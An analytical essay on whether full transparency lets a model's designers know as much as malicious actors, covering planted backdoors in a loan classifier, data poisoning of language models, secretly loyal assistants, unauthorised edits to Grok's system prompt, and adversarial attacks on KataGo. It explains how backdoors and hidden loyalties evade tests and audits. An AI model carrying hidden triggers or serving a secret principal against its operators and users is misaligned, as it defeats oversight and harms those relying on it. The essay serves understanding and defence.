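# Can Full Transparency Stop Malicious Actors From Knowing More About a Machine Learning Model Than Its Designers?

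## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules the program follows. In machine learning, the programmer picks a general form for the program, gathers examples of the task and runs a procedure called training, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. The finished program is called a model, and the numbers are called its weights. After training, the weights determine what the model outputs for each input. Models that write text have billions of weights.

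The people who make a model may be unable to list the rules it follows, because nobody wrote them down. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain as exactly why it produced one word and not another. Anthropic's engineers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training procedure, but the mechanisms inside the model form during training.

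Gaps in what a model's makers know about it matter for security, because an outsider who studies the model or an insider who tampers with it may know of behaviour the makers have missed. One argument is that full transparency would close these gaps, because no malicious actor could know more than the designers about a model that was completely open and completely understandable.

Designers here are the people who build, train and maintain a model and are accountable for it. A malicious actor is an insider, a supplier or an outsider who wants to make the model serve purposes its designers would reject. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot see or do not understand. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person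 does not then know everything relevant to understanding it. One model can therefore be opaque to its designers and less opaque to someone else, and the worry about malicious actors depends on this possibility.

"Full transparency" covers both disclosure and intelligibility, which people often confuse. Disclosure means making a model's weights, code, data or records available to someone. Intelligibility means that a person understands the model well enough to predict what it will do. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) was concerned with disclosure when he weighed objections to full transparency, such as the loss of privacy when datasets become public. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) deals with language models whose makers publish everything, and it counts low interpretability among the obstacles to securing them. The training data of the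 leading models is too large for people, or even automated tools, to search thoroughly enough to find vulnerabilities. Such models are fully disclosed but hard to understand, and the argument needs both disclosure and intelligibility to be complete.

### A bank and its loan classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the danger with the example of a bank that pays an outside firm, called Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. This one takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and outputs a decision to approve or refuse the loan. Before using it, the bank tests it on applications that it kept out of the training data. The classifier does well because Snoogle has trained it properly for ordinary applications.

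Snoogle has also kept a secret way to alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The change might affect only the last digits of the amount requested. For example, if the classifier would refuse an applicant $20,000, the applicant could ask for $20,013 and get the loan. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people who want to be sure of approval.

The hidden mechanism is a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only under a secret condition called the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues define it as a pair of procedures. The first trains the classifier, *h̃*, and produces a secret key. The second takes the key and any input *x*, and returns a new input *x′* that is very close to *x* but that *h̃* classifies the opposite way. If the two possible labels are +1 and −1, then *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

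The bank's test misses the backdoor because applications almost never contain the trigger by chance. Suppose one ordinary application in a billion does. A bank that tests 10,000 ordinary applications then has about one chance in 100,000 of finding one with the trigger. The bank therefore learns only how the classifier treats ordinary applications, while Snoogle's customers will send applications that contain the trigger.

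An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong or unexpected output. If the bank's classifier would rightly have refused an application but approves it after Snoogle's small change, the changed application is an adversarial example. Attackers also find adversarial examples without a backdoor, in models that nobody has tampered with, by exploiting quirks left over from training. Snoogle doesn't have to search for them because its key works on every application. So a malicious actor can come to know more about a model than its designers do, either by planting behaviour in it or by discovering behaviour already there.

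The danger extends beyond loan classifiers to language models. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, passed on a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery about language models that strangers have edited and put online for others to download. A backdoored copy passes its tests and answers normal requests, and its trigger can be a rare phrase, a customer's name or a future date. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by changing a few dormant neurons (small computing units inside the network). They argued that weights need as much scrutiny as code, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*.

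### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the case for transparency runs as follows.

1. Designers are ignorant of some exploitable behaviour because the model is opaque to them.
2. Explanation, documentation and auditing can remove that opacity entirely.
3. Every designer then has the same complete understanding of the model.
4. Nobody can know more about a model's behaviour than a person who understands it completely.

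Therefore full transparency prevents malicious actors from knowing more about the model than its designers.

Explanation means any method that describes why a model produces its outputs. Documentation means the written record of the model's data, training and testing. Auditing means a structured examination of the model, often by people who did not build it.

In the example, the bank's staff count as the designers because they specify the classifier, run it and are responsible for it. Snoogle is a malicious supplier. The bank does not know about the backdoor because nothing it can read in the weights reveals one. Suppose its analysts could look inside the classifier, get an honest record of how Snoogle trained it, and have auditors review it until the whole team understood it completely. They would then know that a request for 20,013 dollars gets a different answer from a request for 20,000,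 and Snoogle would no longer be the only one who knew about the backdoor.

The example also shows how much the steps assume. The bank is ignorant partly because neural networks are hard to read, but also because Snoogle lied to it, and a better method of reading weights would not give the bank an honest training record. The step from removing opacity to shared understanding also needs a defence, because one analyst may understand the classifier while a colleague does not, and that analyst may leave.

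### Which parts people assert

The argument is a reconstruction. Researchers, institutes and governments assert parts of it when they call for interpretability (the study of why models do what they do), but none of those discussed below combines all four steps.

Few dispute that designers only partly understand their own models. The US government's plan for AI, which the archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), acknowledges that technologists know in outline how language models work but often cannot explain a specific output, which makes any one system's behaviour hard to predict. The plan's introduction, reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025) by CNAS, a Washington think tank, also promises to keep advanced technology from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors", though it does not connect this threat to designers' limited understanding. One of the CNAS commentators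 adds that a model may lean towards an ideology because its most useful training data does, without any developer choosing it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 every leading AI company had a team whose job was to work out what its own AI was doing.

The claim that people can remove the opacity entirely has fewer defenders. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) come nearest to it in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. They argue that people cannot outwit a cleverer human opponent but can always open an AI system and inspect its calculations, so that "with the right tools, no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". That conclusion depends on the tools, because being able to inspect every calculation is disclosure, and intelligibility would require tools that turn the calculations into understanding. They expect those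 tools to take years more work than training models does, and were asking for federal money to develop them.

Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of a model's problems, though not all of them. These include weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. He suggests that people who could look inside models might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of finding each one by chance or by searching for it. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years. A scan that was very likely to catch most problems would be very valuable to the bank, but a Snoogle could still design its backdoor to be one of the problems the scan misses.

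*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes part of this claim. It argues that interpretability can expose faulty reasoning behind correct outputs and anticipate failures before they appear in a model's behaviour, which the bank would need, provided that claims about the model's internals are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Security researchers have begun to build on the same idea. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that monitors a model's internal activity for patterns such as "create content" and "personal information" and combines them into rules that detect misuse such as writing phishing messages. This kind of monitor can catch a known type of misuse even if no one understands the whole model.

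The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* is the memo that most directly links ignorance to security. It starts from the premise that even developers cannot fully understand the most advanced systems, counts planted backdoors among the dangers, and proposes interpretability as a "front-line defense against vulnerabilities". It also acknowledges scepticism about the field and recommends testing and control measures alongside interpretability. Some of that scepticism comes from inside the field. Institute for Progress' *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* notes that, a month after Amodei's essay, the head of interpretability research at Google DeepMind published a post titled "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI".

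Writers on regulation make the claim about auditing, again in a weaker form. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) says that disclosure rules for automated systems share the premise that making such systems legible reduces harm. It separates "audit transparency", which opens a system's design, training data and outcomes to regulators, from "operational transparency", which informs the people the system evaluates. It says that audit transparency narrows the information gap between regulators and companies. That is a much weaker claim than saying the gap closes, and it concerns regulators rather than the designers whose knowledge the argument is about. None of these works defends the idea that all of a model's designers would come to share one complete understanding.

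### What the conclusion rests on

The last step is that nobody can know more about a model's behaviour than a person who understands it completely, which is true almost by definition. If the bank's analysts know what the classifier will do with every possible application, Snoogle cannot know anything about its behaviour that they don't. Snoogle may still know more than the analysts about other matters, such as which applicants have paid for its service, but those are facts about Snoogle's business.

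The last step is only this safe if "complete understanding" has a very strong meaning. A bank that holds the weights can already compute the classifier's answer to any application it thinks of trying, so in a weak sense it knows everything about the model's behaviour. But Snoogle knows which of the countless possible applications to try and the bank does not, so the last step is false in this sense. In the strong sense, the analysts must also know where, among all possible inputs, the model departs from what they intended. The last step is then true, but the argument depends entirely on the earlier steps, which require explanation, documentation and auditing to give every designer this knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model no efficient procedure can do this, even with access to the weights and training data.

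Even if full transparency could stop malicious actors from knowing more about a model than its designers, they could still know just as much. Cryptographers have long treated that as the normal situation. They follow the principle that a secure system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) traces to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military communication. On that view, a good design has to withstand the enemy's full knowledge of it, and that knowledge does not improve a bad design.

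Sharing information about a machine learning model can make it less secure. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with nine attacks and 181 models, some of which had defences against such attacks. Attackers prepared adversarial examples on a stand-in model and then tried them on the real target. They succeeded more often when both models had defences or neither did. The accompanying game-theoretic analysis confirms that merely knowing whether a model has defences can sometimes be enough to damage its security. Disclosing this fact can therefore help an attacker even though it only tells them what the defender already knows.

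Designers also have to act on what they learn. Amodei argues that even if researchers identified every concept and mechanism inside a model, a gap would remain between theory and practical value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) asks whether anyone would need to understand a model's mechanisms if some other method could guarantee its safety. It predicts that such analysis will remain indispensable in the near term, because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss, but recommends combining it with other safeguards. A bank that discovers Snoogle's backdoor still has to withdraw or repair the classifier. If it publishes the trigger first, any applicant can use it to get a loan.

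## What makes a model a black box

The argument's first step is that designers are ignorant because the model is opaque, and its second is that this opacity can be removed. But people call a model opaque for different reasons, and removing one kind of opacity can leave another in place. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of learned models. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* concludes from that paper that policy should depend on the source of the opacity.

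Secrecy makes a model a black box when a company or government agency keeps its files from everyone else. Even when the files are public, the model remains a black box to most people because they cannot read code. Complexity prevents even experts who have every file from understanding the model. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between machine learning, which adjusts many quantities at once, and the scale on which people reason.

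The bank from the earlier example faces all three. Snoogle hides its real training record. A branch manager who receives a copy of the weights doesn't know how to use it. The bank's best analyst can open the file and run the classifier on any application, but still can't tell which applications it treats strangely. A contract or a court order can end the secrecy, and the bank can hire more analysts, but the classifier would be just as complicated.

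### Opaque to whom

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, made opacity relative to a person and a time, as in the definition given earlier. The elements relevant to understanding a process can vary between people. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements.

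People can overcome ordinary opacity by studying the model, so the classifier may be less opaque to the bank's analysts in June than it was in January. Essential opacity remains however long they study it. Humphreys thought most scientific computing is essentially opaque to people, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

The words "in practice" matter here. Humphreys called it a fantasy to settle such questions by imagining a future computer that instantly works out every state of a system. The argument for transparency should also be judged by what people can do in practice, since the bank's analysts have to understand the classifier before Snoogle's customers start applying for loans.

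San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. That seems right, and it is awkward for the second step, which requires people to remove opacity entirely, not just reduce it.

### A rule and a network

Suppose the bank had never gone to Snoogle and had written its own rule, with three fields. It takes the applicant's yearly income and existing debts, both in thousands of dollars, and the number of years at the current address, and computes

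score = income − 2 × debts + 3 × years.

The bank approves anyone who scores 40 or more. Anyone can check by hand that an applicant who earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and has lived at the same address for four years scores 50 − 20 + 12 = 42 and gets the loan.

A reader can also see what the rule does in general, including where it goes wrong. Someone with no income and no debts who has lived in the same house for 14 years also scores 42. The bank presumably doesn't want to lend to people with no income, and its staff can find this flaw by reading the formula, without testing any applications.

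Now suppose the bank uses a small neural network. It has 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total before passing it on. The first hidden layer has 20 × 100 weights and 100 biases, the second has 100 × 100 weights and 100 biases, and the output has 100 weights and one bias:

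2,100 + 10,100 + 101 = 12,301.

This model is tiny by current standards. At 500 numbers to a page, the bank could publish all of it in a 25-page booklet. A reader could then work out whether one applicant gets the loan, which would take 12,100 multiplications, or about 34 hours at ten seconds each. To find out how the network treats an unusual applicant, such as one who asks for $20,013, the reader would have to repeat the whole calculation.

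Yet the booklet is complete. Together with the layout of the network, those 12,301 numbers determine the answer for every possible applicant, including any that a backdoor would let through. But the reader cannot work out the consequences. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but learning the rules does not tell anyone whether White can.

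### Three senses of a transparent model

The rule is easier to understand than the network in several distinct ways, which Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated.

A model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can understand the whole model at once. Lipton calls this simulatability, and a model has it if someone can step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The three-field rule meets this standard, but a prediction that requires 34 hours of multiplication surely doesn't.

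Neural networks can be opaque, but so can simpler kinds of model. Lipton points out that a very large linear formula, a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of tests. With 30 yes-or-no fields, it needs at most 30 tests to decide any one case, so each decision is easy to follow. But those fields have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations of values, and the full tree can have a separate end point for each, which is far too many for anyone to take in.

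A second sense, decomposability, requires every part of the model to have a meaning that a person can state. In the three-field rule, each year at an address is worth three points. Nobody assigned a meaning to the 57th unit in the network's second layer, and it may not have one that a person could state.

Even a part of a model with an obvious meaning can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. He also describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A reader could see the asthma weight and still draw a dangerous conclusion, because the weight doesn't show how hospitals treated those patients.

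The last sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with data nobody has seen yet. Deep networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote, and researchers did not understand why their training procedures worked as well as they did. This kind of transparency would help the bank least, because Snoogle did not follow an honest training procedure, and even a complete theory of training would only describe what an honest one produces.

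### Following one calculation

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and distinguishes three kinds of transparency that even competent experts can lack. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Any of these can exist without the others.

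Even hand-written code can be structurally opaque. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that had gone unnoticed even though experts were already using both packages.

Run transparency reveals faults that reading the code would not. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data. Similarly, a bank's software might store a missing income as 999,999. A sound classifier would then approve applicants who left their income blank, and the fault would show up only in the records of its inputs.

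A neural network's opacity is mostly functional. Creel grants that someone with the weights and an input can, at least for a smaller network, trace the response of every neuron and predict the classification. But they may still be unable to say why the network got the answer right, or how much each neuron contributed. They know how the *learning* algorithm works, but not how the algorithm it produced classifies inputs.

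This leads Creel to object to Lipton's strictest test. Tracing one input to its output shows only that one path through the model is clear, and some models have a few simple paths and many complicated ones. A program that immediately stops with an error message on some inputs would be easy to follow in those cases but might be baffling in all others. Anyone who wants to predict unexpected behaviour needs to know how the parts work together, because there are too many inputs to trace them all.

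A computer could trace all of them in a small enough case. If the bank's network took 30 yes-or-no fields, a machine that scored a million applicants a second would get through all 1.07 billion combinations in about 18 minutes. With 60 such fields it would need roughly 36,500 years, and real loan applications also contain amounts and dates, so the method soon becomes impractical.

Where it does work, it produces a list of 1.07 billion decisions, which would take 34 years to read at one a second. A computer could search the list, but the bank would have to tell it what to look for. The bank has no list of the right decisions to compare these with, and if it had one, it would not have needed to train a model. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the same difficulty. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, Weinberg says, it would produce a mountain of tape, and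 it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

### Why the argument needs both disclosure and intelligibility

The booklet of 12,301 numbers discloses the model completely, but a reader could understand very little from it. Ananny and Crawford (2016) observe in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes assume that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The bank could make this mistake in good faith if it demanded and received the weights, filed them, and told its regulator that the classifier was transparent.

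Intelligibility without disclosure fails in a different way. Suppose Snoogle kept the weights secret and gave the bank a one-page description of the classifier, clear enough for any analyst to predict its decisions on ordinary applications. Snoogle would leave the backdoor out, and the analysts, though they understood the description, would have no way to check it against the model.

So the second step of the argument has to give the designers both the actual model, with an honest account of where it came from, and a way to work out what it does with inputs that nobody has tried. People can order the first, disclosure, and a bank can write it into a contract. The second, intelligibility, depends on whether anyone has a method that works, and researchers are still developing methods for neural networks.

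### How much opacity people choose

Some writers think that talk of black boxes excuses the people in charge too easily. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) goes furthest, calling it a category error to say that a computer system cannot be understood. Somebody decided that the system was fit for some purpose and must have had reasons, which others can demand to see. On this view, a system is opaque because those who control it have chosen to leave it that way or have been too lazy to change it.

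Kroll thinks people can understand a system without reading its mechanism. They can ask what it was for, which alternatives its makers rejected and how they tested it, and they can measure its inputs and outputs. For example, a credit model might learn to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes may go with a good income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower can buy them just for the loan application. Kroll expects a competent review to reject the model for that reason. He says organisations that deploy learned models without such care are committing "malpractice".

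*The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 essay by the Oxford law professor Cofone, makes a similar case from a recent dispute. The dispute is over nH Predict, a tool that the insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists at STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. A US Senate investigation found that the company's refusals of such care more than doubled after it adopted the tool. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appeals succeeded, but fewer than one in 500 patients appealed.

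None of those figures requires anyone to understand the model. The company had them and fought for years to limit what it disclosed, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal policies, training materials and the workings of its AI review board. Cofone, much like Burrell, divides opacity into complexity, a gap in literacy and deliberate secrecy, and considers secrecy the most consequential. Cofone gives little weight to the usual excuses for secrecy, such as trade secrets and the fear that people will game the system.

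The people who build the largest models are the main source of the claim that even developers don't understand them. Amodei admits that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and thinks people outside the field are right to worry about it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, says that how general-purpose models behave and acquire new abilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". If that is true, developers cannot be keeping an explanation of their models from the public, because they don't have one.

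Companies that publicize how little they understand their own models deserve a little suspicion. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that the mystery helps them sell their products and hides things they do know. They know what data they trained on, how they selected it, and what is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts in front of whatever the user types. Salvaggio's example is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which owed its distinctive character largely to a line in its hidden prompt. He accepts that Amodei is right about the inner workings of the networks, but writes that "Interpretability is not transparency," and by transparency he means disclosure.

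Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) leaves open whether the opacity of language models comes from physical reality or from a calculation of costs and benefits, but it says that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time. Speed is probably not the problem. Creel notes that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, and programmers understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. An analyst who slowed the bank's network to one multiplication every ten seconds would learn nothing more about the unusual applicants.

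The two sides disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, but calls the barrier illusory because somebody chose to build the system that way. Cofone acknowledges that engineers often cannot say exactly why a specific input produced its output, but adds that they can still report error rates and describe tests.

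Kroll and Cofone seem right about secrecy and missing records, and largely right about lack of skill, since an institution can pay for expertise. They are also right that using a network is a decision, since the bank could have kept its three-field rule and fixed it. But the developers are right about the opacity that remains once the bank has chosen the network, because no order from its managers will produce an account of what 12,301 numbers do for every possible applicant.

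That remainder matters most for the argument about malicious actors. Companies usually keep secrets from the public, not from themselves. UnitedHealth learned nothing about its own tool from the court's order, which gave its opponents in the lawsuit documents it already had. When designers hold all their own files and still don't understand their model, the cause is complexity. The exception is a supplier like Snoogle, which keeps secrets from the designers themselves, so the bank has good reason to demand every record Kroll lists. Those records would show what Snoogle claims it set out to build and how the classifier performed on the cases that were tested, but the backdoor works on applications that appear in neither.

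## How someone can know more than the designers

A malicious actor can know more than a model's designers by planting behaviour in the model, by discovering behaviour that nobody planted, or by having plans the designers don't know about. The argument's first step is that designers are ignorant because their model is opaque. Opacity accounts for some of the malicious actor's advantages but has little to do with others.

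### Behaviour someone planted

Snoogle could plant its backdoor because it ran the training. An outsider can sometimes plant one through data poisoning, which means changing a model by slipping chosen examples into its training data. Language models are vulnerable to this because their developers collect much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page.

Researchers used to measure the danger of poisoning by the percentage of training text an attacker controlled. If an attack required 0.1% of the text, a larger model, which trains on more text, would take more poisoned documents, and at some size the attack would become impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters,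 and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how hard a text is to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken, and the trigger raised the score by more than 200.

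For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. They averaged 1,680 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the clean documents were about the same length, roughly one document in 620,000 was poisoned.

A tester would also be unlikely to find the trigger by chance. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues gave an existing model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Phrases similar to the trigger did not activate the backdoor, so a tester who guessed almost correctly would have seen only normal behavior.

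The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Here the trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Gibberish is simple to teach, and more complicated behaviour may take more than 250 documents. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that follows, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Thirteen billion parameters is also small by current standards. Still, the result removes the main reason to think that size alone would protect the largest models.

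In this kind of attack, the designers have the weights, the code and even the poisoned documents, somewhere among millions of others, but they don't know that some of the documents are bad. This fits the argument's first step well, because that fact is the only thing hidden from them. Souly and colleagues even see an advantage for defenders, who can inspect their data and their finished model after the attacker has committed to a set of documents. But the same paper also cites work in which attackers taught a model its response to a secret prompt without the prompt or the response appearing in the training data, so a search of the data that found nothing would not rule out an attack.

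A poisoner who plants documents on the web doesn't know whether the developer collected them, whether a filter removed them, or whether later training erased their effect. Until the poisoner can test the trigger on the finished model, they know only what they tried to plant. Snoogle, by contrast, could test its key before delivering the classifier.

### Loyalties with no fixed trigger

In the backdoors described so far, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the response, but a secret loyalty can leave both choices to the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without the knowledge of operators, auditors or users.

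Suppose the bank also buys a chat assistant from Snoogle. If the assistant has an ordinary backdoor, it might recommend Snoogle's profile-cleaning service whenever a customer types a certain code word. If it has a broad secret loyalty, it is generally disposed to help Snoogle, in ways that depend on the situation. It might play down a customer's complaint about Snoogle or nudge a manager to renew Snoogle's contract, though Snoogle specified neither action. Some cases fall in between, such as an assistant that does Snoogle one particular favour under one particular condition, which is hard to distinguish from a backdoor. Researchers have trained proof-of-concept loyalties into models with public weights, and auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to detect them.

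An attacker who installs a broad loyalty knows less about the model's behaviour than Snoogle knew about its classifier. They know whose interests the model was trained to serve, but they can't list what it will do, and they may be wrong that the training worked. So it would be odd to say that they understand the model better than its designers do. They know one fact that the designers don't, though it would make many innocent-looking outputs suspicious.

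The designers have an advantage here because only so many people and institutions are plausible principals, whereas a trigger can be almost any string of characters. The bank could check whether its assistant treats Snoogle differently from comparable suppliers, then repeat the check for each of the other candidates. The position paper considers this a real starting point for defenders, which seems right, although testing for favouritism across thousands of situations takes far more work than trying one suspected trigger.

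The paper's examples of principals who might want to install a secret loyalty are a hostile state, an executive at an AI company and other powerful actors. Any of them would need a way into the training process. An employee who can alter training data or code has one, and a contractor who supplies examples or an intruder who steals an employee's access may have one too. It is much less certain that a stranger could install a loyalty by publishing web pages, because the poisoning experiments above taught models simple responses and nothing as general as that.

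An executive who has a model trained to favour them is both a designer and a malicious actor, though the argument treats these as separate people. If every designer understood the model completely, the executive's colleagues would discover that it favours the executive. But the executive may also decide which colleagues can inspect the model.

### The change to Grok's instructions

People can also alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's normal review, and the company did not name the person who made it.

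xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review and would set up a monitoring team to work around the clock.

For some hours, one person knew why Grok was behaving strangely, while most of xAI presumably did not. The opacity of Grok's neural network had very little to do with this, because the new instruction was text that a colleague could have read by opening the file. xAI had failed to adequately control who could edit that file.

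Publishing the prompts makes such an edit riskier, because outsiders can compare each version with the last and question odd lines. But publishing a file doesn't prove that the running system uses it. Someone with access to the live system could change the prompt there and leave the public copy alone. Outsiders would then have to detect the change from Grok's answers, which is how users noticed the problem in May. Of xAI's measures, the compulsory review does the most to prevent a repeat, and xAI could have introduced it without publishing anything.

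Two episodes in July 2025 show how much can go wrong after publication. Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI blamed outdated code that had activated unwanted instructions for about 16 hours. Users also found that a new version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* includes this case in its evidence. xAI called the behavior unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is correct, nobody had written an instruction to consult Musk, and reading the whole prompt would not have revealed the habit, because it came from the weights. xAI's promise did not cover the weights.

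### Behaviour someone discovered

The best-studied case of outsiders discovering a weakness comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its liberties, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

David Wu's KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its code, its weights, and earlier versions of its network from throughout training are all public. It learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 64 visits it is already better than any human player.

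Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position and use the outputs, but had no access to the weights. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It did so by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

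So they trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo made ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

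The adversary is a bad Go player that loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games. Without computer help, he beat a KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

Disclosure had not revealed this weakness to KataGo's designers before others found it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

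The designers did know something about the flaw, though. Wu, writing under his username in a forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*, said that he had tested other Go programs a couple of years earlier and found that they had great trouble with ring-shaped groups. The new development, he wrote, was that someone had automated a program to play for such positions. Wu knew of the flaw, but nobody had shown that an opponent could trigger it in almost every game. Likewise, a bank might know that its classifier is unreliable for odd loan amounts without realizing that someone could make a business of exploiting this.

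Wu also offered a theory about the cause in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours. To count a group's liberties, each stone could pass a running total to the next. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the total returns to the stone where it started and the count continues. A ring with six liberties would seem to have 12 after two laps and 18 after three, so a group in serious danger would look safe.

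Wu estimated that large rings affect the result in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. He supported the theory by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the other important features, KataGo no longer misjudged them. He was more than 70% confident that the theory was broadly right.

Wang and colleagues also compared the internal activity of KataGo's network on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activity differed most in a few channels of the 26th layer. The researchers presented this finding as a good place to look further, and it is far from explaining the flaw. So although KataGo is fully disclosed, people still only partly understand it, even where it has a known flaw.

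In December 2022, Wu spent several hours choosing positions from the adversary's games and had KataGo start 0.08% of its practice games from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a KataGo network playing at 1,600 visits. But when the researchers trained their adversary more against the improved network, it started winning again, with a slightly different ring.

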